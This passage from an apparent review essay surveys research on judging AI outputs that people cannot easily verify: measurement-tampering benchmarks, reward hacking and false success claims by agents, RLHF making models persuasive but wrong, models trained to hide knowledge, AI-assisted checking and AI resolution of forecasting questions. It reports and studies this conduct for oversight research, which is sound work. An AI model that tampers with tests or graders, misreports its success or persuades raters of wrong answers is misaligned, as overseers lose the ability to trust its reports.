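Several newer methods try to extract a model's latent knowledge directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on earlier work that recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. It trains a second persona within the model to report what the first leaves out, partly because some studies had found that models explain their own workings better than other models can. Experiments by Karvonen and colleagues give some reason to doubt this advantage, since other models trained on the same data predicted a model as well as it predicted itself.

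*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good its evaluator is, and varies the evaluator's quality. After training, the model answers as if its evaluator were ideal. The hope is that it has learned how answers change as evaluators improve and can extend the pattern. But the first counterexample in the table seems to apply too. The model could learn what a very careful person would conclude, and a sufficiently strange plan would also fool that person.

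In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to withhold a fact and then tested ways of getting it out. One technique was much less effective on a model that hid a single word than on the others, until the researchers combined it with a request for the word in another language. They suspect the difference was a quirk of how they had trained that model. They could tell when a technique had worked because they knew the word, whereas the judge with the camera has nothing to compare the answers with.

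### Detecting falsified measurements

Researchers can test detectors in artificial settings where they know which measurements are false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of examples, each with several measurements that are meant to show whether a desired result occurred. When all the measurements look good, the example is a real positive if the result did occur and a fake positive if it didn't. One fake positive is a function that is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

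The detectors could be trained on a set of simple examples where the measurements were always right and a larger set where the measurements were sometimes wrong. The larger set had no labels showing which examples were fake. Roger and colleagues then measured how often a detector rated a random real positive above a random fake one, and compared that rate with the rates for simple baselines and for a detector trained on the true answers.

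| Set | Desired result | Measurements | How the new techniques did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Three readings taken by the program | Four beat the baselines |
| Stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | Three findings by an imaginary auditor | Three beat the baselines but stayed far from the detector that had the answers |
| Text | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a rewritten version | Two beat the baselines |
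| Functions | A short program is correct | Between five and ten tests | None clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe the diamond result inconsistently. They write in the text that no technique came close to the detector that had the answers, but their summary table lists all four as coming close. The failure on functions matters more, because they consider that set the closest to a problem developers will soon face. The models also predicted the test results poorly on that set, so the detectors had little information to use.

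The technique that did best on the stories uses cases where the measurements contradict each other. If the bank's website shows a profit and the bank denies it by telephone, something has probably interfered with one of them. A detector trained to recognise such cases can check for the same signs where all the measurements agree. The technique relies on the assumption that successful interference resembles interference that partly failed.

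Later detectors have had similarly mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for unusual internal activity in models trained to give wrong answers under certain conditions. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers don't consider the method ready for high-stakes use.

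*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) used an AI judge to look for misleading scores in 2,385 records of AI agents at work. On 53 records that people had labelled by hand, it found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied an answer from a source instead of deriving it. It wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest ones. So 94% of its flags were right, but this is partly because most of the sample was dishonest. If it did equally well on the 970 plans that looked good, it would flag about 15 of the 20 bad ones along with about 158 of the 950 good ones, and only 9% of its flags would be right. (With just 12 honest records, the rate of false alarms is very uncertain.)

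With software, researchers can often check the outcome directly. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) compares the score an agent reports with one from a clean copy of the scoring program. It treats a mismatch as inconclusive without direct evidence that the agent changed the scoring code or read hidden test files. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reruns the grader before treating an agent's claim of success as false, because a recorded failure may be the grader's mistake. If the grader can't be rerun, the paper leaves the suspected false claim unconfirmed. Even a confirmed false claim doesn't show that the agent knew it was false, which is the question about latent knowledge.

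### Wrong answers that people approved

A judge can also be wrong when she has all the evidence and all of it is genuine. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common form of training, developers train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that get high rewards.

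In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (units a little shorter than a word) and a model's argument for one answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Other people had already determined the correct answers by working for longer. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests.

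| Task | People's error rate before training | After training | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, people also became fully confident in wrong answers more often. If a model is certain of a wrong answer and the judge is 75% sure the answer is right, she gives the model a Brier score of 0.25 when the correct score is 1.

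Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation for the rise in approval. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the original code cut the reading passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

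They had also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. When they kept these changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so using the full passages explains most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result was fragile in other ways too. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward or on programming problems, about a third of which the code had cut short, and they didn't repeat the human study.

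Their results weaken the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but not the evidence that people approve wrong answers. Under time pressure, the readers and students approved 30 to 47% of wrong answers even before the training, and up to 70% of those from a model that had learned to be persuasive without being able to check the facts.

People can also fail to recognise honest work. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a small study from an independent laboratory, ten volunteers read 29 pairs of sessions in which an AI system claimed to have followed instructions about how to do a task. They had only the text to go on, and the researcher had chosen difficult examples. Their agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.13), and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the system had complied. A judge who distrusts confident reports can therefore make as many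 errors as one who believes them.

### Help from a second model

A second model could check the first model's answer, argue against it or write better tests. This will make people more accurate only if it can find mistakes that they would miss. Suppose an assistant watches the same camera as the judge and tells her that a plan looks safe. Before asking, her belief that the plan is safe should be 950/970, or 0.979. If she treats the assistant as an independent witness who is right 90% of the time, she will raise it to 0.998. But the assistant would have said the same about the 20 bad plans, so the true chance is still 0.979. She has become more confident without becoming more accurate, much like the people in Hong and Roth's study who saw explanations.

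In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), three AI models read wrong programs that had passed their tests. All three did well on programs from a small model. But two models from leading laboratories scored only 0.592 to 0.639, a little above chance, when they read their own wrong programs. The best reader, GPT-5.6, did somewhat better on these programs but still far worse than on the small model's. The study covers only two such models, so it can't show that errors always become harder to spot as models improve, but it suggests that an assistant may be least useful on the answers people most need help with.

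Explanations seem to help people more when they give both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers from an AI system that was right half the time. Explanations that supported the answer led people to trust many wrong answers. When the explanation gave points for and against, people accepted 57.3% of the answers, and 40.9% of those they accepted were wrong, the lowest rate of false trust in the study. Even with these explanations, people judged only about 60% of all the answers correctly, about ten points better than guessing.

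*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, some participants had to consider a system's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it freely. In the other, two groups checked long answers by GPT-4 through online research, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The second experiment is a demanding test of assistance because GPT-4 may overlook the same problems when it gives guidance as when it wrote the answers. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, so good results on ordinary mistakes may not carry over.

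### Deciding how a forecasting question came out

Somebody has to look up the outcome before a forecast can be scored, though people who score forecasts usually treat it as given. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) stresses that this is a separate skill from forecasting. The resolver has to find evidence about a past event and apply the question's rules to it, rather than come up with good probabilities.

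On Polymarket, a large prediction market, a participant proposes an outcome and others have a limited time to dispute it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) explains that an undisputed proposal becomes final, and that holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed ones. Unclear wording can lead to contested results. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) adds that a few large holders can influence UMA votes. It also describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship that could mark only one outcome as true, although the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. A forecaster who foresaw the shared title could not have expressed that prediction in the market.

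The recorded date can also be wrong. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) points out that markets settle some time after the event, and that the delay depends on the settlement process rather than on when the news came out. The paper therefore dates each event by the first online report that satisfies the market's rule.

Some questions have no usable answer. *CruxBench* (2026) examined 50 unresolvable questions and found that half failed for lack of data. One of these was whether a company's revenue on a given day would exceed $200,000. A live dashboard showed the figure, but news sources kept no record of daily values. Another 18% concerned events or data that came after the question had closed.

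Resolvers also make mistakes when the answer exists. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that people's proposed answers to questions in the UMA system were right 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on Polymarket questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used newer models to write and resolve 1,499 questions. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

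An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors. The system had given the wrong answer to two questions and had answered two others that it should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a range from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of their questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. Gemini on its own would never have cancelled any, because it tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

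Reversed answers do the most harm to good forecasters. If a forecaster gives probability p to what really happened, and the resolver reverses a share e of the answers at random, her average Brier score worsens by

e × [p² − (1 − p)²] = e(2p − 1)

If 2% of answers are reversed, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.9 to what really happened loses 0.016, while one who gives 0.6 loses 0.004. Small differences between forecasters' scores, such as the 0.015 between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) in this study, therefore need careful treatment.

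That gap could also be misleading because Gemini both made forecasts and helped to resolve the questions. If it misreads a question in the same way both times, it gets credit for a wrong forecast. If it gave 0.9 to the wrong answer on 2% of the questions and then resolved them to that answer, each of these forecasts would score 0.01 instead of 0.81. This would improve Gemini's average by 0.016, slightly more than its lead over GPT-5. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the expert found only two reversed answers, which is too few to rule it out.

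Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn of a related problem with tests on past events, where information from after the forecast date can reach the model. The model may then already know the answers, as the models in He's study may have, and correcting every resolution would only make it look better at forecasting.
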